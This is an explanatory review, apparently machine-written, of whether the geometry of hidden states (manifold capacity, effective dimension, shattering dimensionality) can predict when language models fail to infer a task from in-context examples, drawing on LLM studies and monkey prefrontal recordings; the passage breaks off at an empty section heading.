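# Representational geometry as a predictor of whether a model infers the intended task from examples

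## Inferring a task from examples and the ways it can fail

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task that it picks up from its prompt alone, with no change to its weights. The prompt typically holds a few demonstrations, which are worked input-output examples, and then a new input. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, use an example of this kind:

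```
apple -> red
banana -> yellow
grape -> purple
lemon ->
```

Most readers would infer that the task is to name the fruit's colour and would write "yellow", though the prompt doesn't state that rule. The model has to infer the intended task, meaning the rule the prompt's writer had in mind, and sometimes it fails. Researchers have looked for signs of such failures in the geometry of the model's internal activity, which describes how cleanly groups of internal states separate and how many dimensions they fill. It is not yet known whether that geometry can predict a failure or only accompanies it.

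### Hidden states and the output matrix

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The vector at one token and one layer is called a hidden state.

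After the last layer, the output matrix converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token. Each token has a row in the matrix and scores highly when the hidden state points in that row's direction. In the fruit prompt, anything the model has computed about colours and lemons must reach the hidden state at the last arrow to affect the answer, so many studies measure the hidden state there.

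A hidden state can also hold information along directions that the output matrix barely uses. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two sources of low accuracy. The hidden states for different answers may be poorly separated, or they may be well separated but the output matrix uses the wrong direction to distinguish them.

### The two-stage account

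The usual theory of in-context learning goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example prompt gives Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 puts the most probability on "Polish". On their account, a theme runs through each document in the training text. A biography, for instance, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such text well must learn to guess the theme from what came before, and the same skill picks out the task behind a list of demonstrations. Han and colleagues write the account as

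p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | D) dz

Here D is the set of demonstrations, x the new input, y a possible answer and z a possible task. p(z | D) is the probability of each task given the demonstrations, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of each answer if z were the task. The integral averages over all candidate tasks. Prediction therefore has two stages, inferring the task and then applying it to the input.

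To illustrate the first stage with invented numbers, suppose only two tasks are possible for the fruit prompt, "name its colour" and "name any word that goes with it". The second is ten times more probable at the outset, but each demonstration is eight times more probable under the colour task. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of colour by eight, so after three demonstrations the odds are 512 to 10, or about 51 to 1. In general, a rival task's weight relative to the intended one is multiplied by exp(n·r), where n is the number of demonstrations and r is the average log-likelihood ratio of the rival to the intended task. If r is negative, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. If r is zero, because both tasks predict the demonstrations equally well, more demonstrations of the same kind do not change the odds.

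Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised model whose training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random text generator. Prediction becomes optimal as demonstrations accumulate, provided the intended task is distinguishable, meaning that the evidence in each demonstration against every rival task outweighs the error that arises because a list of unrelated examples looks unlike ordinary text. When rival tasks are too similar to meet this condition, longer examples still reduce the error, so the inputs themselves carry information about the task, as does their pairing with answers. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) adds that accuracy mainly reflects whether the model can tell tasks apart when there are few demonstrations, and learning within the right family of tasks when there are many. Separation between tasks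 should therefore matter most in short prompts, if it matters at all.

The formula describes what a good predictor would output, but a model need not compute it literally. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training builds the inference rule into the network, which does not explicitly use Bayes' rule when it answers. Real models also depart from the formula. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) examined the martingale property, which requires roughly that a learner's forecast not drift, on average, as it takes in its own predictions. Language models violate this property, according to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024). Under the formula, a task with zero probability in pretraining can never gain weight. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) addresses this limitation, since a model may still perform such a task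 by chaining subtasks it knows. Despite these limits, the formula remains useful for sorting errors.

### Three kinds of failure

**The model infers the wrong task.** In one task from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), the model must name the producer of a product. Given "Bluesmobile", the correct answer is "Dodge", but the model sometimes answers "The Blues Brothers", the film in which the car appears. The paper hypothesizes that the components carrying the task were too weakly active to overcome word association.

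**The model infers the right task and carries it out badly.** Han and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to find the first word of a given part of speech in a sentence. When they added extra prompting, a simple classifier could identify the task from the model's hidden states in 97% of cases on average, up from 68%, but the model's accuracy on the task rose only from 25.5% to 34.4%. This pattern is what one would expect if execution were the bottleneck, though the classifier's success does not prove that the model's later layers use the same information.

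**Demonstrations can fit more than one task.** Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight animal descriptions, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of the dogs right, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. The demonstrations fit both "say which animal this is" and "always say cat", so answering "cat" is wrong only because the prompt's author intended the first task.

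When the demonstrations carried nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", models put 42–67% of their probability on those labels and under 0.2% on "dog". Liu reads this as further evidence against the Bayesian account, but the objection seems weak. "Foo" is very unlikely under a task whose only answers are "cat" and "dog", so a Bayesian learner that saw these labels would also abandon that task in favour of "answer with one of these odd words".

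A wrong answer rarely shows which failure caused it. The model that answered "The Blues Brothers" may have failed to infer the task, or it may have inferred the task but not learned who made the car. The main reason to examine hidden states is to distinguish these failures.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Early experiments tested whether models use the pairing of inputs with labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the demonstrations' inputs but replaced their labels with random ones from the same label set. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, each with two methods of scoring answers, which gives the "12 models" in their abstract. They tested the models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt, but ran the two largest on only six of the datasets.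 Random labels lowered most models' performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3–16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5–16 points under the direct method, which scores each answer given the input. Removing the input-label format left models performing about as badly as they did with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that models may ignore the task that the demonstrations define and rely instead on what they learned in pretraining. Results on individual datasets can differ from the averages, however. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

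Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divided the ability in two. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the labels taken separately, without using which input goes with which label. Task learning means acquiring a new mapping from the pairs. They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters:

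| Prompt | Labels in the demonstrations | Ability it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct, in natural words | Both |
| Random | Natural words, assigned at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, assigned consistently | Learning |

Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations, and with 16 demonstrations the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their scores on correct natural labels. It rose less steeply for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) than for sentiment. Pan and colleagues admit that the label settings may not cleanly separate task recognition from task learning, since a model could solve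 the abstract-label task by mapping the pattern back onto a concept it already has, which would be a more advanced form of recognition.

Later work overturned the strong reading of Min's result. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test at every prompt length and recorded the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered that probability, and lowered it more as the number of demonstrations grew. Min and colleagues had stopped at 16 demonstrations, used only one model above 20 billion parameters and measured no probabilities. Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen, identifying which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, and LLaMA-2 models learned it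 from demonstrations. A weaker form of Min's finding still holds. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, found that demonstrations mostly establish which labels and format to use, and add little to a model's ability to distinguish between classes.

Flipped labels are a harder test because the demonstrations contradict what the label words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the demonstrations but scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models barely changed. The model size needed to learn flipped labels is less certain than this suggests, because *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports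 that every model it tested, including models of about 1.3 billion parameters, could learn them on tasks answerable from the context.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. It splits a model's preference for the correct label (the difference in log-probability between the two labels) into one part that follows the demonstrations and another that follows the words' meaning. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, these parts were 1.07 and 1.10, so they almost cancelled out when the labels were flipped. In the 8-billion-parameter model they were 3.90 and 2.85, so the demonstrations outweighed the words' meaning. When the two parts are nearly equal, a small change in task or wording could change which label the model prefers. A small model that doesn't follow a flipped rule may therefore have picked up the rule but had a stronger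 prior.

### Label manifolds and task clouds

Studies of hidden states use the word "separable" for two different things. A task cloud is the set of hidden states for all prompts that demonstrate the same task. A label manifold is the set of hidden states for all inputs that share a correct answer. Consider two tasks that both use the labels "foo" and "bar". In the sentiment task, "foo" means pleasant and "bar" unpleasant; in the topic task, "foo" means food and "bar" travel. Two queries then give four prompts:

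| Prompt | Task in the demonstrations | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sentiment | The soup was cold | bar |
| B | Sentiment | The train was spotless | foo |
| C | Topic | The soup was cold | foo |
| D | Topic | The train was spotless | bar |

A and B are in the sentiment task's cloud but on different label manifolds, while C and D are in the topic task's cloud. A model could represent A and B far from C and D but still mix A with B. It would then distinguish the two tasks but could not yet answer the sentiment task. A model could also separate A from B cleanly because it represents sentiment regardless of what the prompt asks for. It would then get C and D wrong by classifying them by sentiment instead of topic.

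The task clouds that Han and colleagues measured therefore bear on p(z | D), while the label manifolds that Kirsanov and colleagues measured bear on p(y | x, z). A result about one does not carry over to the other. Task clouds can also separate simply because the prompts contain different kinds of text, so a fair comparison needs similar inputs across tasks. Han and colleagues built their tasks that way.

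### What a forecast needs

Many studies show that representational geometry correlates with accuracy, but this doesn't establish that geometry can predict whether a model will infer the intended task. A predictive measure must use activity from before the model produces its answer, and it must also work on cases not used to set it up. Researchers often choose the layer or threshold that gives the clearest result. If they make that choice using the same prompts they use for the final score, the measure will seem more predictive than it is.

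The geometric measure must also predict better than the obvious simpler baseline, the model's own confidence. This is the probability the model gives to its preferred answer, which can be read directly from the output matrix. Confidence is a serious baseline, since Kossen and colleagues found that random labels made Falcon models visibly less certain on a sentiment task even where accuracy hardly changed. But when all eight of Liu's demonstrations carried the label "foo", models gave "foo" more than 92% probability, so high confidence did not indicate whether they had found the task the author intended. Geometry would be worth measuring if it caught cases like that.

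A cloud consists of many prompts, and its separation from other clouds is a single number for the whole task. That number might predict that a model will do worse at finding adjectives than at finding nouns. To predict whether a single attempt will fail, a researcher needs a measure that differs between points in the cloud, since each attempt is one point. The distance to the boundary between two clouds is one such measure.

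## How separability and dimension are measured

The simplest way to divide two groups of hidden states is with a linear boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. A neuron that compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can separate its inputs with little more than a linear boundary. A language model's output matrix ranks one answer above another in much the same way. Most measures of separability are therefore based on how easily linear boundaries can divide the groups.

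### Separating points

Suppose P points lie in N dimensions and each carries one of two labels, which allows 2^P different labellings. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, start from Cover's counting theorem, which gives the number of labellings that a boundary through the origin can separate:

C(P, N) = 2 · Σ (P−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to N−1

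For four points in two dimensions, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16. In three dimensions it gives 14, and in four dimensions all 16. The theorem requires that the points avoid special alignments, such as two points on one line through the origin. A boundary that need not pass through the origin can separate as many labellings as one that must, but has one more dimension.

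When P = 2N, half of all labellings of the P points in N dimensions are separable. When P and N are large, the separable fraction drops abruptly from nearly all to almost none as P/N passes 2, so the capacity for single points is 2.

When there are no more points than dimensions, a boundary can separate the points under any labelling, even a random one. For example, if a researcher collects 100 prompts and each hidden state has 1,000 entries, some boundary will always divide the prompts perfectly. Perfect separation of the points used to fit the boundary is therefore no evidence of what the model has computed. The researcher has to test the boundary on new points or reduce the number of dimensions until separation starts to fail, as is done when measuring manifold capacity.

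The physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended the theory to boundaries that must keep a minimum distance κ, the margin, from every point. Her formula for the capacity α is

1/α(κ) = ∫ (t − κ)² φ(t) dt, from t = −∞ to κ

where φ is the standard normal density. With no margin the integral is 1/2, which gives back a capacity of 2. With a margin of one standard deviation of the points' projections, capacity drops to about 0.52. Insisting on a safe distance is expensive.

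### Separating clouds

A label manifold is a cloud of many points, and a boundary separates it from others only if all its points fall on the correct side. Chung and colleagues first worked out how much this requirement can reduce capacity, the number of clouds that can be separated per dimension. Suppose there are P clouds in N dimensions, each spreading along D directions. If the clouds shrink to points, capacity is 2. If they stretch without limit, the boundary must run parallel to all D directions of every cloud. That uses up PD of the N dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate P points, so capacity falls to 2/(1 + 2D). With D = 5, capacity lies between 0.18 and 2, a range too wide to be much use.

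Chung and colleagues estimated capacity using anchor points, which extend the idea of support vectors from single points to whole clouds. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin, and the few data points closest to that boundary, called support vectors, fix its position. With clouds, the direction of the best boundary is a weighted sum of one anchor point per cloud. The anchor point may lie on the cloud's edge or inside it, and it moves when the other clouds rotate. Each cloud therefore has a distribution of anchor points, from which they computed a radius and a dimension. Capacity is then close to that of balls with the same radius and dimension.

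The derivation assumes randomly oriented clouds, random labels, and very large numbers of both clouds and dimensions. Real clouds are not randomly oriented, because sentences about joy and sentences about surprise are likely to vary in similar ways.

### The critical number of dimensions

Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, developed the theory into a framework called GLUE, from the initials of the title's first words. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, give its definitions in a form that applies to measured data:

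1. Project all the clouds onto a random subspace with N′ dimensions.
2. Check whether a linear boundary still separates them.
3. Repeat with many random subspaces and record how often separation succeeds.
4. Find the smallest N′ at which it succeeds at least half the time. This is the critical number of dimensions, N_crit.

Manifold capacity is α = P/N_crit. Clouds that lie far apart remain separable when projected onto a few dimensions, so they have a low N_crit and a high capacity.

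In a brain, N_crit is roughly the number of randomly chosen neurons that a downstream cell would need input from. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* distinguishes this from the performance of an optimal decoder with access to every neuron. A support vector machine can use one direction that separates the classes well among thousands, whereas a random projection onto few dimensions keeps only a small part of any single direction. Capacity therefore describes an average case, but training has fixed which directions a language model's output matrix reads. This is one reason why capacity and accuracy can diverge.

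Researchers don't need to run the projections, because GLUE gives N_crit as an average over random vectors. For each random vector **t**, a solver searches for the combination of cloud points, with a plus or minus sign for each cloud's side of the boundary, that best lines up with **t**. N_crit is the average squared length of **t** along that combination. Each cloud's anchor point is the weighted average of its own points in the combination, so points that matter more for separation count for more. Chou and colleagues then rewrite the result as

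N_crit = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + R⁻²))

The effective dimension D is the number of directions along which the anchor points vary. It falls when different clouds vary along the same directions. The effective radius R is the spread within a cloud relative to the distance of its centre, and it falls as the centres move apart.

The effective utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1. A low Ψ means that the network has compressed its clouds more than was needed to separate them. As a cloud shrinks towards a point, R approaches 0 and R⁻² grows without limit, but capacity remains finite even for single points, so Ψ must fall.

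A made-up case with ten clouds shows how the parts combine:

| Change | D | R | Ψ | N_crit | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Halve the dimension | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Halve the radius | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Double the utility | 5 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 0.4 |

In real networks the three quantities tend to change together, so such clean comparisons are rare. The formula is also true by definition, because Chou and colleagues define D, R and Ψ as ratios of averages that cancel to leave N_crit. The formula is useful for finding out why capacity changed, but whether capacity is related to accuracy has to be tested with data.

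### Participation ratio

A simpler measure of dimension uses only the variance of a cloud. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies and the variance λ along each. The participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but one accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Variances of 2, 2 and 2 would give 3, and a cloud with all its variance in one direction would give 1. Kirsanov and colleagues describe the ratio as roughly the number of dimensions needed to explain 80–90% of the variance. In the example, the two largest directions explain 83%.

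The participation ratio of a cloud does not depend on where the other clouds are, so two clouds with a ratio of 2 could lie far apart or on top of each other. Kirsanov and colleagues nevertheless use it to measure dimension in language models, and take the largest distance between any two points in a cloud as its radius, because both are easier to interpret than the effective versions. However, inserting these values into the GLUE formula would not reproduce the capacity they report.

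### Four points: a square and a tetrahedron

Neuroscientists often ask about the arrangement of experimental conditions instead of the shape of each cloud. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain the idea with four stimuli: a circle or a triangle, in red or blue. The average response to each stimulus is one point. The four points can have these positions, where h is a height to vary:

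| Stimulus | Position |
|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0, h) |
| Red triangle | (1, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0) |
| Blue triangle | (1, 1, h) |

When h = 0, the points form a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other. When h = 1, they form a regular tetrahedron, in which all points are equally far apart.

The three ways to split the four points into two pairs are by shape, by colour and by exclusive-or (XOR), which puts the red circle and blue triangle in one pair and the red triangle and blue circle in the other. On the square, the two points in each XOR pair sit at opposite corners, so the lines joining them cross and no straight boundary can separate the pairs. On the tetrahedron, the third axis separates them.

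*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines **shattering dimensionality** as the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all such balanced splits. Despite its name, the measure doesn't count dimensions. Without noise, the tetrahedron scores 1. The square scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83, if the decoder can only guess on the XOR split. The paper's experiment had eight conditions, which allow 35 balanced splits. A high score means a simple readout could learn many different rules from the same activity.

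**Cross-condition generalisation** is the accuracy of a decoder on conditions left out of its training. For example, a decoder might learn to tell circles from triangles using only the red stimuli, then be tested on the blue ones. On the square, the boundary halfway between the red points also passes halfway between the blue points, so the decoder gets both right. On the tetrahedron, both blue points fall exactly on the boundary, so the answer depends on noise and accuracy is 50%. Bernardi and colleagues average this accuracy over every choice of training and test conditions, and consider a variable abstract when the average is significantly higher than for randomly placed points.

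**The parallelism score** measures the geometry behind this. The arrow from red circle to red triangle is the direction that codes shape for red stimuli, and the blue stimuli have a corresponding arrow. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, using the pairing of points that gives the highest value. With the positions above, the score is (1 − h²)/(1 + h²).

| Arrangement | Shattering dimensionality | Generalisation for shape | Parallelism score for shape |
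|---|---|---|---|
| Square, h = 0 | 0.83 | 100% | 1 |
| Bent square, h = 0.3 | 1 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Tetrahedron, h = 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The two ends of the table show the trade-off. The tetrahedron supports any rule, but nothing learned from red stimuli transfers to blue ones, while the square generalises but rules out XOR. The middle row is a compromise in which lifting two opposite corners slightly makes XOR separable and leaves the arrows nearly parallel. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes the same operation as a twist that turns two parallel edges in opposite directions, creating a new axis. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found that a surprisingly wide range of distortions gave high scores on both measures. However, at h = 0.3 the gap that separates the XOR pairs is only 0.3, so moderate noise would close it while shape and colour remained readable.

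A variable can also be abstract because the representation contains little else. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who must look left or right depending on the country. Suppose the brain had one pattern for all crossings in left-driving countries and another for all crossings in right-driving ones. A decoder trained in cities to distinguish the two kinds of country would also work in the countryside, but the activity could not be used to tell whether the pedestrian was in a city. Generalisation would be perfect, while shattering dimensionality would be close to chance. In the square geometry, the type of country and the city-or-countryside setting are encoded on separate axes.

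Ordinary decoding misses these differences. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A decoder could read all 35 splits of the digits from the last hidden layer, with average accuracy of 0.96, but only decoders for the two splits the network had learned to report generalised across digits better than chance. Successful decoding alone is therefore weak evidence that a network's activity is organised around a rule.

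Generalisation can also fall below chance. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained to tell whether a player was on the left or right of a screen scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the player had chosen, and 0.32 on the prey the player had not chosen. A score well under 0.5 means that the same axis encodes left and right in reverse, so a readout that ignored the reversal would make systematic errors.

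How a subject learned a task may affect which variables become abstract. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compared how individual neurons coded context in two sets of stimuli. The correlation between the sets rose from −0.15 at the start of learning to 0.37 at the end, by which time a decoder trained on one set worked on the other. Fascianelli and colleagues studied two monkeys that were equally accurate at following visual cues. While the cue was on screen, its shape was abstract in one monkey, and the rule it stood for was abstract in the other. The monkeys' reaction times differed correspondingly. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't imply equal geometry, so geometry may carry information that accuracy lacks.

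In all these results, the held-out conditions are new to the decoder but not to Bernardi's monkeys, which had met every one of them many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a decoder's generalisation is a good guide to how an animal would handle a new situation, but their experiment included no such situations.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

Some researchers report that high-dimensional activity is good and others that it is bad, partly because they use "dimension" for different measurements.

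| Quantity | What it describes | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class dimension | The directions along which one cloud spreads | Language models (Kirsanov and colleagues); image classifiers (Chou and colleagues, 2026) |
| Between-condition dimensionality | The directions spanned by the average responses to different conditions | Recordings from monkeys (Bernardi and colleagues; Fascianelli and colleagues), often through shattering dimensionality |
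| Pooled dimension | The directions filled by all hidden states together | Studies that compute one set of variances for a whole layer |

A small within-class dimension makes a given set of clouds easier to separate, as the GLUE formula shows, while a large between-condition dimensionality makes more rules separable, as the tetrahedron shows. A network could have both if its clouds were tight and flat and their centres pointed in many different directions. The task decodability score that Han and colleagues used belongs in none of these rows, since it measures separation between task clouds.

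Pooled dimension mixes the spread within clouds with the spread between their centres. If two clouds share a centre and each has a variance of 1 in the same ten directions, the pooled participation ratio is 10. Moving their centres three units either side of the middle, along one of those directions, raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 10 and lowers the pooled ratio to 19²/109, or about 3.3. Each cloud still has a dimension of 10, but the labels are far easier to tell apart. When there are many labels and their centres move apart in many directions, the pooled ratio can rise instead. A drop in pooled dimension therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing whether the spread within clouds or the spread between centres changed.

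Different measures of the same arrangement can give conflicting results. Bernardi and colleagues found that an arrangement could have few large principal components but high shattering dimensionality, because a decoder can use a small component if there is little noise along it. Whether a higher within-class dimension is better depends on the task. Among image classifiers of similar accuracy, Chou and colleagues found that a higher effective dimension was associated with better performance on new categories, although it makes the existing ones harder to separate if nothing else changes. Reducing the dimension may help separate existing categories by discarding variation that would be needed to separate new ones.

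### Practical limits

**Sample size.** A cloud of n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so its participation ratio cannot exceed n − 1. If the true cloud varied equally in 1,000 directions, 50 sampled points would give a ratio of about 47. Measured capacity, by contrast, tends to fall as the sample grows, because the boundary must classify each added point correctly. Comparisons between models or prompts therefore need the same number of points in every cloud. Chou and colleagues draw 50 points per class and analyse the classes in pairs. For recordings from animals, *Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning* averages capacity over 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of trials, and excludes animals that never had at least five neurons recorded at once.

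A neuron responds differently each time the same stimulus appears. Bernardi and colleagues also recorded relatively few of their neurons at the same time, so they built artificial trials by drawing each neuron's spike count from a separate trial of the same condition. These artificial trials don't preserve any tendency of neurons to vary together, which can change how well a boundary separates the conditions. Language models have neither problem, because a researcher can read the whole hidden state at once and the same prompt gives essentially the same state each time. The spread of each cloud of states therefore comes entirely from the sentences and demonstrations the researcher chooses, and a narrower choice will make the clouds look better separated.

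**Layer and token.** In image classifiers, the obvious place to measure is the layer before the last, which a linear readout turns into the answer. In language models, Kirsanov and colleagues average the hidden states over the tokens of the input sentence to see how the model has processed it, and take the hidden state at the last token to see what is available for the answer. Both measurements can be made at every layer, so a model with 36 layers has 72 capacities for one set of prompts, and some of them may correlate with accuracy by chance.

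Capacity, within-class dimension and cross-condition generalisation all require the inputs to be sorted into classes first. This is harmless when studying finished experiments but awkward when forecasting, because the correct answer is still in doubt. If the demonstrations fit two tasks, the sorting depends on which one the prompt writer intended, so the same hidden states can form well-separated label manifolds under one task and tangled ones under the other. Researchers could track pooled dimension on unlabelled prompts, but its changes are the hardest to interpret.

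## Monkeys: dimensionality falls when a memory task goes wrong

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) compared the geometry of brain activity on correct and error trials of a memory task. They used recordings from 237 neurons in two monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex, a region that supports short-term memory and rule-following.

On each trial, a monkey saw one object and then, after a short delay, a different one. It had to remember both objects and their order through a further delay, and was then tested. In recognition blocks, the monkey saw another sequence and released a bar if the two sequences matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. Each block lasted 100–150 trials. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

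### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many of the neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning their firing depended on more than one aspect of the task. The mixing is linear when the separate effects add up. For example, a neuron might fire three extra spikes per second in recall blocks, four extra when object A comes second, and seven extra when both are true. One recorded neuron had nonlinear mixing. It responded mostly to objects A and D in second place, but only in recall blocks and only when object C had come first. No sum of separate effects for the test, the first object and the second object produces that pattern.

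Nonlinear mixing of features adds dimensions to the representation. If every neuron responded only to colour, to shape or to a sum of the two, the circles and triangles in the earlier example would form the flat square. A neuron that fires only for red circles and blue triangles raises two corners of that square by the height h.

Researchers can easily overlook such neurons because averaging over conditions may hide their preferences. Rigotti and colleagues showed that these neurons still carry information. They added noise to each neuron's activity so that its average response was the same in recognition and recall blocks, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. Early in the trial, a decoder could no longer tell the two kinds of block apart. As the objects appeared and the number of conditions grew, its accuracy rose towards its level on the original data. Decoding the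 identity of each object gave similar results.

### Counting the rules a decoder could learn

Noise makes it hard to count directly how many directions the average responses span, so Rigotti and colleagues counted classifications instead. A binary classification assigns a 0 or a 1 to every condition, and 24 conditions allow 2²⁴ of them, or about 16.8 million. The researchers estimated how many of these a linear decoder could carry out on held-out trials. Calling that number N_c, they took the dimensionality to be

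d = log₂ N_c

If the decoder can carry out every classification, d is 24, and each dimension lost halves the number of classifications it can carry out. The method is closely related to shattering dimensionality, which averages the decoder's accuracy over classifications instead of counting the successful ones.

The researchers give the formula as an approximation for large numbers of inputs. For the flat square, a boundary can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, all except the two XOR ones, so d is 3.8 even though the points span only two directions. Noise also affects d, because a classification counts only if it works on held-out trials. A fall in d can therefore mean that the average responses have moved closer together or that responses vary more from trial to trial.

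In the middle of the second delay, d rose as the decoder received more neurons, then levelled off near 24. To go beyond the 237 real neurons, the researchers made extra ones by relabelling the objects, for example by treating a neuron's responses to A, B, C and D as responses to B, D, A and C. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single aspect of the task gave fewer than eight dimensions, which is about what separate effects allow, with three directions for the first object, three for the second and one for the kind of test.

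### Correct and error trials

The monkeys made too few mistakes in recognition blocks to analyse, so the comparison covers only recall blocks, which have 12 conditions and a maximum d of 12. It uses the 121 neurons with enough error trials, for which the numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4%. Rigotti and colleagues measured activity in an 800-millisecond window in the middle of the second delay, before the monkey saw the test objects.

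The dimensionality d was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations, including changes in average firing rate and in the variability of single neurons.

The monkeys still remembered the objects on error trials. A decoder trained on correct trials identified the first and second objects as accurately on error trials as on held-out correct trials. Further checks showed that this match was not just due to accuracy reaching its ceiling.

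To find out what had changed, the researchers split each neuron's response into a linear part, which is a sum of separate effects, and a nonlinear remainder. After they removed the linear part, d was still significantly higher on correct trials. Removing the nonlinear part instead made the difference negligible, so the drop came from weaker nonlinear mixing.

Twelve average responses can differ along at most 11 directions. Separate effects of the first and second object can account for six of them, and the other five can arise only from nonlinear mixing. Dimensionality could therefore fall through the loss of those five directions while both objects remained readable from the activity.

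Rigotti and colleagues suggest that downstream neurons need the combinations to produce the right response. They also argue that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to influences unrelated to the task. Too much variation from these influences could scramble the representation of the combinations from trial to trial while leaving that of the separate objects intact. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it did not disrupt the nonlinear component to see whether errors followed.

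### Whether the drop predicts errors

Rigotti and colleagues describe dimensionality as predictive of behaviour. The activity they analysed came before the monkey's response, so the response cannot have caused the drop in dimensionality. But they sorted the trials into correct and error after the experiment, and did not use a measure developed on some sessions to forecast mistakes in others.

The measure d also could not predict individual mistakes, because it describes a whole set of conditions. The researchers did not record all the neurons at the same time and, like Bernardi and colleagues, relied on artificial trials, so neither monkey ever produced the exact patterns they analyzed.

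Pooling the error trials could also lower d by mixing different mistakes. A monkey might confuse the order of the objects on one trial and choose the wrong object on another. If its neurons strongly encoded a combination each time, but the combination varied, the pooled trials would still give a low d.

The monkeys also already knew the task, so in the two-stage account their mistakes belong to the stage of applying a known task, p(y | x, z), rather than the stage of inferring it, p(z | D). The experiment shows that geometry can change when an animal fails to carry out a task it knows, but leaves open whether the same happens when an animal misjudges which task it faces.

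### Errors in other experiments

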